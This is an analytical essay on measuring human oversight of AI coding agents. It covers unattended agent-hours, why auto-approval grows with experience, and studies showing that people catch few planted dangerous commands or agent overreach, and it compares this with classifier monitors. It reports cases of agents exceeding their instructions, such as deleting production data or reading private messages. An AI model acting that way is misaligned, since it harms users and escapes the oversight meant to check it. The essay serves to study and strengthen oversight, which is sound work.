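It is easier to remember one recent session than to average a month. Long and colleagues did something similar in their interviews with developers who run agents in parallel. They asked participants to share their screens, walk through a real project, and explain which sessions they watched and which they skimmed or ignored. The participants also divided their coding time between one AI session (48.6%), several in parallel (45.3%) and no AI (6.1%). A survey can't inspect anyone's screen, but it can ask about a particular piece of work:

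1. "Think of the last job that an agent finished for you, in any product. For how many minutes did it work, leaving out time it spent waiting for you? If several agents worked on the job, add their minutes together."
2. "For how many of those minutes did nobody have the agent's work in view? Again, count each agent separately."
3. "How many jobs did agents finish for you in the past seven days? Include scheduled and overnight jobs."

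The questions use "job" because people disagree about what a session is. They avoid words such as "unsupervised", which sound like an accusation. Let *t*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ and *n*ᵢ be person *i*'s answers to the three questions in order. If the last job is typical of that person's week, then

unattended share of agent-hours ≈ Σ *n*ᵢ*a*ᵢ ÷ Σ *n*ᵢ*t*ᵢ

Three invented respondents show why the third question is necessary.

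| Respondent | Minutes in last job | Minutes out of view | Jobs in the week | Estimated minutes in the week | Estimated minutes out of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 0 | 40 | 400 | 0 |
| Ben | 30 | 15 | 20 | 600 | 300 |
| Chloe | 480 | 460 | 5 | 2,400 | 2,300 |
| **Total** | **520** | **475** | **65** | **3,400** | **2,600** |

The estimate is 2,600 ÷ 3,400, or 76%. Without the third question, the analyst would get 475 ÷ 520, or 91%, because Chloe's single long job would count only as much as each of Ana's forty short ones. Averaging the three people's own shares gives 49%, because that method gives each person, rather than each hour, equal weight.

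One job is a very rough guide to a person's week. Chloe might have answered just after a two-minute fix, and the estimate would then miss her overnight work. With a thousand respondents, these accidents of timing largely cancel out, but with a hundred they may not. People who answer in the morning are also more likely to report an overnight job, so the researcher should send invitations at different times of day. Counting people as attending whenever they had the work in view is also a generous test, since they may not have been watching it. The researcher could add a fourth, optional question about why the respondent chose that permission mode.

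The best source of people to survey is a vendor's or employer's list of accounts. A researcher could draw names from it at random, oversample heavy users because they account for many of the hours of use, and give each heavy user less weight in the result. Employees will answer more honestly if an outside researcher collects the answers and the employer sees only totals.

### Checking the answers against logs

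Neither Salerno and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues compared their respondents' answers with logs. A researcher could do this with respondents who agree to it. Logging has to be on during the week the survey asks about, so it would be best to recruit at companies that already export agent logs. Each volunteer would answer the questions first, so that the log doesn't prompt her memory. A program on her computer would then send only the length of her last job, the number of jobs that week and the total running time, under a random code that links them to her survey answers.

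The researcher should compare survey answers with logs separately for interactive work and background runs. Suppose volunteers' answers imply 1,000 minutes of each, but their logs show 1,000 interactive minutes and 2,000 background minutes. If all the background work was unattended and all the interactive work was watched, the unattended share rises from 50% to 67%. The researcher can then double the background minutes reported by people who didn't share logs, provided they forget about as much as the volunteers do. That is doubtful, because someone who breaks company rules by using bypass mode has a good reason not to share logs. Comparing the two groups' survey answers would reveal some of the difference between them.

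The check also has to cover the same products as the survey answer. Most respondents use more than one agent, so a Claude Code log may show fewer minutes than a person reported because it leaves out their work in Codex. Asking respondents which product they used in their last job avoids most of these false mismatches.

Whether anyone was watching is much harder to verify. If a volunteer reports that nobody saw the last 40 minutes of a job, but the log shows that she typed a correction halfway through, her answer is wrong. A log without keystrokes can't confirm her answer, because she may have watched without typing. So *q*, the fraction of automatic-approval time during which the user was away, has to be estimated from the survey. If that estimate is 60% instead of the 40% assumed earlier for the invented company, the company's unattended share of agent-hours rises from 57% to 62%.

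## Why does automatic approval rise as users gain experience?

Experienced users of Claude Code let it run without approval prompts about twice as often as new users. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to growing trust. But the same difference would appear if experienced users had preferred automatic approval from their first day, or if people turned it on once and never turned it off. The published data can't yet separate these explanations, and more than one probably contributes.

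### The experience curve

In Anthropic's February 2026 study, users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also increased with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Both findings cover interactive sessions by people who signed up after September 19, 2025. Auto mode hadn't launched yet, so these sessions generally ran without its classifier.

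Anthropic interprets the rise in both automatic approval and interruptions as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. With experience, they let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic adds that Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from users changing the settings to suit themselves. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

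The interruption curve is fairly weak evidence of closer monitoring, because the rate is per turn. If experienced users' turns last twice as long, a 9% rate means slightly fewer interruptions per minute of agent work than 5% did before. People also interrupt for many reasons. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user was supplying missing context or a correction; in 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much; and in 19%, the user already had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed the requirements.

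Both curves combine all interactive sessions, so users may be interrupting more in Manual mode while leaving their automatic sessions alone. Separate interruption rates for the two kinds of session would show whether this is happening. Even among experienced users, more than 90% of turns pass without an interruption, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

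### Heavy users may have been different from the start

Anthropic published the study 152 days after the sign-up cutoff. A user who joined on the first day had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750 by then, and anyone who joined later had to average more. Someone who ran one session a day would have reached about 150 at most. The left end of the curve therefore includes nearly everyone, while the right end includes only very heavy users.

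The whole rise could come from differences in which users reach later sessions. Suppose 200 of 1,000 new users are heavy users who choose automatic approval in 40% of their sessions from the first day, and the other 800 are light users who choose it in 15%. Across everyone's first sessions, the share is 20%. Only the heavy users reach session 750, so the share there is 40%, twice as high, even though nobody has changed their behaviour.

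Heavy users seem to differ from other people even before they start using agents. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) examines the introduction of GitHub's command-line agent at Microsoft. Engineers who already created at least two pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of trying the agent than engineers who had created none. They were also more likely to keep using it, defined as being active on at least 5 of the first 14 days. The study didn't cover permission modes, but busy programmers have an obvious reason to dislike waiting at prompts.

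How much freedom people give an agent also depends on the person. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, differences between developers explained far more of the variation in autonomy than differences between activities did. They also cite a survey of 448 Microsoft developers in which people with more AI experience or more tolerance for risk accepted more autonomy. If risk-tolerant people also use agents more, a curve of automatic approval against experience will partly reflect their risk tolerance.

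More experienced users don't always delegate more. In the March 2026 edition of its Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) compared Claude.ai chat users who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. The longer-standing users were more likely to work through a task with Claude in several rounds and much less likely to hand it over with a single instruction. Claude.ai is a chat service, not a coding agent, so this doesn't contradict the rise in automatic approval among Claude Code users, but it is evidence against a general rule that people delegate more as they gain experience.

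The Economic Index also warns of survivorship bias, because its data leave out people who signed up long ago and then quit. The Claude Code curve has the same problem. If people who can't stand approval prompts tend to quit before they find the setting that turns the prompts off, the users who reach 750 sessions will disproportionately be people who found it.

### A setting that people change once

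Even if everyone were alike, automatic approval could rise without any growth in trust. Suppose 20% of users start with automatic approval. Each of the others has the same small chance *h*, in every session, of switching to it for good. After *n* sessions,

share with automatic approval = 1 − 0.8(1 − *h*)ⁿ

To reach 40% after 750 sessions, *h* has to be about 0.00038, or 1 in 2,600. A user in this model is no more likely to switch in her 700th session than in her first. The share still rises because no one switches back. She might switch because a colleague mentions the setting, because she is in a hurry, or because she trusts the agent, but her trust needn't have grown.

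The shape of the curve offers a partial test. Anthropic plots experience on a logarithmic axis, where the distance from 50 to 100 sessions is the same as from 375 to 750. If users had a fixed chance of switching per session, the line would be nearly flat at first and then steepen. The table compares this predicted curve with a straight line on the same axis.

| Sessions so far | Fixed chance of switching (1 in 2,600) | Straight line on a logarithmic axis |
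|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22% | 20% |
| 100 | 23% | 25% |
| 200 | 26% | 30% |
| 400 | 31% | 35% |
| 750 | 40% | 40% |

A result close to the right-hand column would rule out everyone having the same fixed chance of switching to automatic approval, but it wouldn't rule out people simply leaving the setting on once they switch. If some people switch much more readily than others, they do so early and mostly slower switchers remain, so the curve rises sooner and then slows down. Growing trust could also produce either shape.

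Predictions change substantially if some users switch back to manual approval. Suppose users with automatic approval have a 1 in 1,000 chance per session of switching back. The chance per session of switching to automatic approval must then be about 1 in 1,150 to give the same 40% at 750 sessions. At 3,000 sessions, the model without returns predicts 75%, while the model with returns predicts 46% and has almost stopped rising. An analyst who extends the published curve to more experienced users has to choose between such models, and the curve provides little basis for choosing.

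Allow rules can raise the share of fully automatic sessions even if nobody changes mode. Suppose a session counts as fully automatic if no prompt appears, and a typical session includes four kinds of command that need permission. If a user's rules cover each kind with a probability of 67%, about 20% of her sessions will have no prompts (0.67⁴). If she keeps clicking "don't ask again" until the probability is 80%, the share rises to 41%. She has only made decisions about individual commands and never decided to let the agent run without approval.

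### Fatigue, harder tasks and better models

Some users turn off approval prompts because they are tired of answering them. Anthropic's engineers call this approval fatigue and describe two ways to avoid it, a sandbox or bypass mode. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 incident reports, found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. Its explanation is that some users accept the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. Incident reports come disproportionately from people whose agents caused trouble, so they can't show how common this motive is among all users.

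Fatigue and trust both grow with use, but a tired user may still think the agent is as likely to make a serious mistake as it was when she started using it. Salerno and colleagues found that how closely practitioners check an agent depends on time pressure, the importance of the task and the consequences of an action, as well as on trust. According to Anthropic, Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

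Approval prompts become more tiresome as tasks get larger. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a message from a user whom Claude rated as a novice at the task set off about five actions, compared with 12 for an expert. If one action in four needs approval, the novice answers about one prompt per message and the expert three. Some of the gap remained when the researchers compared similar work done in the same month with the same family of models, with each step up the five-level expertise scale associated with 9% more actions. Expertise here means knowledge of the task rather than experience with Claude Code, but people who use an agent every day may well acquire both.

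The work also changed during the study. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, and the estimated value of the average session rose by 27%. A user's 700th session therefore tends to involve different work from her tenth, partly because it happens later.

Better models are another explanation, because users' later sessions also tend to use newer models. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) describes the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, midway through the period covered by Anthropic's data, as a jump in reliability that sped up the adoption of coding agents. Someone who joined in September and switched to automatic approval in December may have been responding to the new model, and might have made the same choice if she had joined in December.

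People have less reason to step in when the agent makes fewer mistakes. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This fits the explanation, though growing trust could also explain the drop in interventions.

This doesn't conflict with the rise in interruptions among outside users, because the two measures count different things. A typical Claude Code session has about four turns, so interrupting 9% of turns would mean about 0.4 interruptions per session. The staff figure of 3.3 must include other kinds of intervention or come from much longer sessions.

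An earlier study of the staff, *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), compared transcripts from February and August 2025. On average, the longest run of tool calls without human input in each transcript grew from 9.8 to 21.2, and the number of human turns fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Average task complexity rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. The two studies can't be joined into one series because, for August, one counts 4.1 human turns and the other counts 5.4 interventions.

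The interviews in the earlier study offer some of the best evidence for growing trust. One engineer compared Claude Code to Google Maps, which he had first used only for unfamiliar routes and later relied on for his daily commute. Others described moving from simple tasks to harder ones. But trust had clear limits, since more than half of the staff surveyed said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work.

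### Following the same people

The best way to remove selection is to compare each person with her own earlier behaviour. No published study does this for permission modes, but *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) does it for a related decision, whether to approve coding agents' pull requests. It compares the early and late halves of the reviews by 400 people, who each reviewed at least ten such pull requests. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the early half to 36.8% in the late half. About 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% less approving, and the rest didn't change.

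Yu and colleagues also tested several rival explanations. The pull requests stayed about the same size, so the later ones weren't obviously easier. In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell over the same months, which suggests that reviewers weren't becoming more lenient overall. The researchers tried to separate experience from the passage of time by fitting a model to each reviewer's decisions. Approval rose with experience for 65% of reviewers and with the calendar date for 46%. This result is helpful but not decisive, because experience and date increase together for each reviewer, and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews.

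Yu and colleagues have more trouble separating trust from habit. Inline comments fell by 22% from the first tenth of reviews to the last, and reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most. They see the drop as a sign of reflexive approval, arguing that a reviewer who had merely come to trust the agent would keep inspecting its code as closely as before. But people usually check a colleague's work less when they have good reason to trust that colleague. Approvals also tend to need fewer comments than requests for changes, so some of the link between rising approval and fewer comments would appear even if reviewers were just as careful. Reviewers would also have had less to comment on if the agents' code improved, and the researchers had no direct measure of its quality.

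In another experiment, *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) asked 56 people to rate their trust in an AI model's answers to questions about videos and then choose how far they would rely on it. Across 392 trials, each one-step increase in a participant's own trust multiplied the odds of choosing more delegation by about 15. A one-step difference in average trust between participants multiplied the odds by about 80. The 95% confidence intervals are very wide, at 7 to 31 and 28 to 231, but both kinds of difference clearly matter, and a curve that pools all users mixes them together. Participants stated what they would do, and did so in a single session, so the experiment can't show how trust develops over months of real work.

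Some researchers doubt that trust is the right explanation. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) questions the standard theory, in which trust in a machine builds in stages as the machine proves competent and falls when it fails. It argues that people come to rely on conversational AI because they feel it lets them do more, and because the conversations change their goals and ways of thinking. Some evidence also suggests that trust and use can move in opposite directions. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite a 2025 Stack Overflow survey of more than 49,000 people, in which trust in AI was falling while developers remained "willing but reluctant" to use it.

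### What would separate the explanations

Claude Code's logs already contain much of the data a better study would need. An analyst could follow each account from its first session and record its permission mode, every change to it, the number of prompts the user has answered and any obvious failures by the agent. These records would help test the explanations, which imply different patterns in the data.

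| Explanation | Each user's share over time | Switches back to manual approval |
|---|---|---|
| Growing trust | Rises after a run of good results | More common after a failure |
| Selection | Stays flat, at a higher level for heavy users | No trend with experience |
| Settings that stick | Jumps once and stays there | Rare, even after a failure |
| Prompt fatigue | Rises with the number of prompts answered | Rare, unless prompts become less frequent |
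| Harder tasks | Rises when the user takes on bigger jobs | More common when she returns to small ones |
| Better models | Rises after a release, for new and old users alike | Less common after a release |

Switches back to manual approval are especially useful for telling trust from inertia. Suppose 1,000 users with automatic approval each see the agent delete something it shouldn't have. If 300 of them return to manual approval within a week, compared with 20 in an ordinary week, users' choice of mode clearly depends on how well they think the agent behaves. If only 25 return, most users are probably just leaving the setting alone. The analyst should ignore switches that last only a moment.

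To separate the effect of better models from that of experience, a researcher could compare users at the same point in their experience but on different dates. If people who joined in October used automatic approval in 20% of their first ten sessions and people who joined in January did so in 30%, the difference can't come from experience. It could come from a better model or from a different kind of newcomer, and a jump in the week of a model release would be evidence for the better model.

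Auto mode became the default on several Claude Code plans on August 14, 2026, which allows a similar comparison. People who joined just before that date should closely resemble those who joined just after. If distrust kept new users in manual approval, many of the later group should switch to Manual in their first sessions and return to auto mode as they gain confidence. If the default kept them there, nearly all of the later group should stay in auto mode from the start.

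This comparison has two weaknesses. First, auto mode has a classifier, so a newcomer might accept it because she trusts the classifier, even if she would never use bypass mode. Second, the new default also applied to existing users who hadn't chosen their own, so someone who joined on August 10 spent only four days with the old default, which is too short to show how habits develop over hundreds of sessions. An experiment that assigned the starting mode at random and kept it for several months would avoid the second problem, and adding a group that starts in a sandbox without prompts would help with the first.

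### How new users hold the average down

The average share of automatic approval can fall while every existing user's own share rises, because new users start with low shares. This effect can be large in a fast-growing product, and Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026. In this invented example, the number of users also doubles, and each existing user's share rises by 5 percentage points.

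| Group | January | February |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced users | 50 people at 40% | 50 people at 45% |
| Joined in January | 50 people at 20% | 50 people at 25% |
| Joined in February | – | 100 people at 20% |
| **Average per user** | **30%** | **27.5%** |

If nobody joins in March and each person's share rises by another 5 points, the average jumps to 32.5%. Someone who saw only the averages would think users had grown more cautious in February and then suddenly relaxed, although they changed at the same pace throughout.

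Weighting by sessions reduces the effect, because new users usually run fewer sessions. If the experienced users run four times as many sessions as everyone else, the share of sessions falls only from 36% to 35% between January and February. Anthropic similarly suggests that most turn lengths stayed stable while the longest grew because new users are less likely to give the agent full latitude.

The default change reversed this effect for any total that includes auto mode. New users who keep the default now start with automatic approval in every session, so rapid growth raises the average even if existing users change nothing. To separate growth from changes in habits, an analyst can group users by the month they joined and compare the groups at the same number of sessions.

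## Does a person who is asked for approval really check?

People who are asked for approval often don't really check. In an experiment with 1,053 testers of a coding agent, people refused only 14% of the clearly dangerous commands that appeared in their approval prompts. In a smaller study of everyday tasks, people refused about 60% of the actions that went beyond their instructions. When a person answers a prompt, that moment counts as attended because she could have stopped the action, but calling the session supervised requires evidence that she reads what she approves.

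### What a 97% approval rate shows

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August 2026 post on auto mode. In an earlier engineering post, Anthropic put the figure at 93%. The company suggests that many users click through prompts by reflex. That may well be true, but the approval rate is poor evidence for it, because careful users would also approve nearly every request if nearly all of them were safe.

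Let *d* be the fraction of requests that a user ought to refuse, *c* the fraction of those that she does refuse, and *f* the fraction of safe requests that she refuses anyway. Then

refusal rate = *dc* + (1 − *d*)*f*

Very different users can all refuse 3% of requests.

| Dangerous requests (*d*) | Dangerous requests refused (*c*) | Safe requests refused (*f*) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 0% | 97% |
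| 0.1% | 100% | 2.9% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 0% | 3.0% | 97% |

The users in the first two rows catch every dangerous request and the user in the last row catches none.

A reviewer can approve requests more often than Claude Code users do and still catch many bad ones. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex's automated reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests to act outside the sandbox in OpenAI's internal traffic, and denied 90.3% of synthetic requests in which an agent overstepped its instructions. The synthetic cases may be easier to spot than real ones.

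The drop in refusals from 7% to 3% could mean that users have become more careless, or that newer models propose fewer commands that anyone would want to refuse.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which Anthropic contrasts with the 3% for individual permissions. But a plan gives users more to disagree with, since it can be safe and still be the wrong way to do the job. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they step in because the agent has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it is about to run a risky or destructive command. Users could therefore be reading plans and permission requests with equal care, even though they reject plans far more often.

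### Planting a dangerous command

A direct test needs requests that people should refuse. For the experiment in Anthropic's August post, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

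Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table were calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
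| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | **937** | **116** | **1,053** |

The testers added very little to the classifier. Requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the two tended to miss the same commands.

Testers also refused the dangerous commands less often as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, some of the decline comes from that difference rather than from fatigue. Fatigue within the session also can't explain why the rate was so low at the start,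 although testers who use coding agents at work may already have had the habit of clicking yes.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose by approving a deletion. That probably made them less careful than they would be at work. Knowing they were in a test could have made them more careful or less. The planted commands were also more obvious than many real mistakes, which should have made them easier to catch.

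One planted command per tester is too few to show how attention is distributed. Perhaps 14% of testers read every prompt and the others read none, or perhaps everyone reads about one prompt in seven. Some manual sessions are very well supervised in the first case, but none are in the second. Two or three planted commands per tester, spread over several days, would distinguish these cases.

Anthropic also sells the safeguard that did best in the comparison, and it doesn't report in its post how often testers refused harmless prompts. Without that number, a person and a classifier are hard to compare, because a reviewer who refused everything would score 100%. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant prompts. He points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands, and he wants more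 independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, and had a model grade each one for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 out of 10 corresponds to deleting rows from a production database. Harm at that level or above that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

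These are shares of flagged sessions. An analyst can't apply them to all sessions without knowing how often the pipeline flags each kind. In the invented example below, the pipeline flags three times as many auto mode sessions and misses no serious harm.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unintended harm | 63 (6.3%) | 72 (2.4%) |
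| Serious unintended harm per 100,000 sessions | 63 | 72 |

Auto mode looks much safer among the flagged sessions but slightly more dangerous overall. It is equally possible that the pipeline flagged a larger share of the manual sessions, in which case the true gap would be wider than the published one.

The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis. A company with strict data rules may refuse, so its sessions would be missing, and such a company may also be more careful with its production systems.

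Users may also choose a mode based on the work. If many users switch to manual approval for production infrastructure, where a severity of 7 is possible, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if people check better than the classifier. A fairer comparison would match sessions by the systems the agent could reach. It would also separate harmful actions that a person approved from those that an allow rule let through in Manual mode.

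### An independent experiment with everyday tasks

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested people who don't work in software. In August 2026, participants supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the tasks participants had set and 7 were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a trip budget.

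One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse each action. They approved 96 of 238 overreaching actions (40.3%). All 34 belong to the randomised sample of 94 participants that Yan reports in an appendix. The full sample has 113 because Yan later recruited more people for a different group.

The group allowed 94% of the necessary actions, so they weren't just refusing at random. Their approval of the overreaching actions varied a lot. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked for a call. Approval for the other six actions ranged from 21% for a public post about the trip to 35% for several others, including reading private messages. Across those six, the group refused 68% of the time.

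In a second group, a model approved eight of the actions itself and passed ten to the participant, including all seven overreaching ones. These participants saw fewer prompts but approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions, so reducing the number of prompts didn't by itself make people stricter.

### Why people refused 14% in one study and 60% in the other

The two experiments differ in almost every respect that could affect attention.

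| | Anthropic's testers | Yan's step-by-step group |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,053 paid testers | 34 people outside the software industry |
| Their main job | A coding task | Supervising the assistant |
| Requests to refuse | One per session, sometimes after 50 or more prompts | 7 of 18 |
| What the prompt showed | A command | A description in plain language |
| Refused | 13.6% | 59.7% |

The frequency of bad requests probably explains much of this. Someone who has just refused a $25 lounge pass has a reason to read the next request, but a tester who has approved forty harmless commands has learned that reading them is a waste of time. Real use of coding agents is much closer to the tester's situation.

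Yan's participants also had nothing else to do, whereas a programmer trying to finish a feature sees the same kind of prompt as an interruption. The participants spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 decisions, about eight seconds each, so they had little chance to get tired.

Users can also check a command better when the prompt explains its effect in plain language. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 31 of its 290 incident reports partly to prompts that showed a command without its effect on the user's files. The command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains, so even an attentive user can't judge it from the prompt. This problem affects Anthropic's result less, because its planted commands were clearly dangerous as written.

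The studies also measure slightly different things. Yan's 59.7% mixes detection with preference, because a participant may have refused the lounge pass only to avoid spending $25, and approving the phone call may have been a sensible choice. Anthropic's 13.6% is closer to measuring detection alone, because hardly anyone would knowingly approve a clearly dangerous command.

The 13.6% figure is more relevant to an estimate about coding agents, but it comes from one experiment by an interested party. It would be reasonable to assume a range of 5% to 60% and to use the upper half only where prompts are rare, readable and fairly often wrong. An experiment that varied only the share of bad requests would narrow the range considerably.

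### People can't easily tell whether they are checking

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills programming tasks to do with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects, or 39%. In 79% of the tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

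The task was to review finished code, so 39% isn't a detection rate for approval prompts. But people are probably overconfident about checking approval prompts too. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, almost half of respondents believed they read permission requests carefully, while one interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests".

Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully review most or all of an agent's code often approve at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to often approve something without close review (70%) than those who hadn't (43%). Heavy users of agents may hear about more incidents and also approve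 more, but the association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long respondents had used agents.

Time spent on a task was a better sign than confidence that a participant had fixed the hidden defect. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. When they fixed it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Using keystrokes to detect whether a user is present may therefore miss the most careful reviewers.

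### What "attended" can mean in a measurement

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish perceived oversight (how well people think they checked), behavioural oversight (what they visibly did to check) and effective oversight (whether they fixed the problem). Surveys measure perceived oversight and logs measure some behavioural oversight, but only a test with known errors measures effective oversight.

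The attended share should therefore count only time when a person could have stopped the agent, and the analyst can report separately how often people stop a bad action. If the two are merged as "supervised", readers can't see the weaker number. A company whose agents are attended for 80% of their hours might have staff who catch one dangerous command in seven, and a manager who reads "80% supervised" would be misled. Analysts also need the detection rate to estimate harm later.

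A company could measure its detection rate by planting harmless fake requests, which Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call canaries. Suppose 100 engineers each answer 50 prompts a day and one prompt in 1,000 is a canary. Each engineer sees a canary about every 20 working days, and the company collects 200 answers to canaries in 40 days. If the engineers refuse 30 of them, the detection rate is 15%, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. More frequent canaries would give a faster answer, but engineers would start looking for them, and the rate would no longer reflect how they check prompts on an ordinary day.

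Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether people spend less time on each review while approving as much as before, and whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise. They warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that people will adapt to any number their employer watches. Delay is also an unreliable sign of careful review. Yu and colleagues found that the median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours in reviewers' early period to 13.5 hours in their late period, while the share of reviews that requested changes fell from 11.2% in the first tenth of reviews to 5.6% in the last. Because reviewers objected less as they slowed down, they probably spent the extra hours on other work.

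### Where human approval is still worth having

Human approval can still be useful for actions that could do serious damage. In the post that reports the 13.6% figure, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In its earlier engineering post, Anthropic describes a switch from careful manual approval to auto mode as "arguably a regression".

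The best argument for keeping a person involved is that the user knows what she meant, while a classifier has to infer it. In Anthropic's earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses the engineers examined, it identified the danger but mistook something in the session for consent. A user who says "clean up the PR" may not mean that the agent can overwrite the project's shared history.

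How much a human reviewer adds to the classifier's protection depends on whether the reviewer reads the request. In the experiment with planted commands, the classifier allowed 116 of 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused 6 of those 116, which would have cut the share of dangerous commands that ran from 11.0% to 10.4%. A reviewer who refused 60% of the 116 would have cut it to 4.4%.

That level of care is practical only if requests are rare. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, Trębacz and colleagues report that 720 of 10,000 actions would have interrupted the user under manual approval. At eight seconds each, approving them would take 96 minutes. If a company asked its engineers only about production deployments and permanent deletions, and there were five of these in 10,000 actions, an engineer could spend five minutes on each and finish in 25 minutes. Many developers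 would welcome this. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code.

Asking less often may not be enough, since Yan's second group saw fewer prompts and was no stricter. The request should also make the approver do some work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend requiring explicit verification before consequential steps and having people record their own view before they see the agent's. Before a deletion, for instance, an engineer might have to type the name of the database and the number of rows she expects to lose. These ideas come largely from research on earlier kinds of automation, and some evidence suggests that users dislike them.

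A fixed rule is safer than an approval prompt for actions that should never happen. A third group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. When overreaching actions came to them for approval under "ask" rules, they approved 67%. Before the task, they had said that an assistant should never do the kind of thing involved in 56 of these actions, yet they approved 24 of those 56. The "never" rules stopped all 31 overreaching actions they covered, but also 11 actions that the day's tasks required, so such rules need to be narrow enough not to block legitimate work.

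## How does the unattended share enter an estimate of how often agents cause harm?

The unattended share is a weight in the estimate. An analyst divides the agents' working hours by what could stop a harmful action: a person, a classifier or nothing. For each part, she multiplies the hours by the number of harmful actions agents attempt per hour and by the chance that an attempt is not stopped, and adds up the results. In the invented example below, 10,000 agent-hours produce 6.3 harmful actions. Assuming that people refuse every harmful request would lower the estimate to 2.9.

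### How chemical engineers do it

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) estimates how often a particular accident will happen at a plant. The standard book on it came out in 2001 from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, part of AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. The method combines four kinds of number:

- The initiating event is the failure that starts the accident, such as a pump that stops. It has a frequency, usually per year.
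- An enabling condition is a state that has to exist for the accident to develop, but is neither a failure nor a safeguard. It has a probability.
- The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a safeguard doesn't work when the plant needs it.
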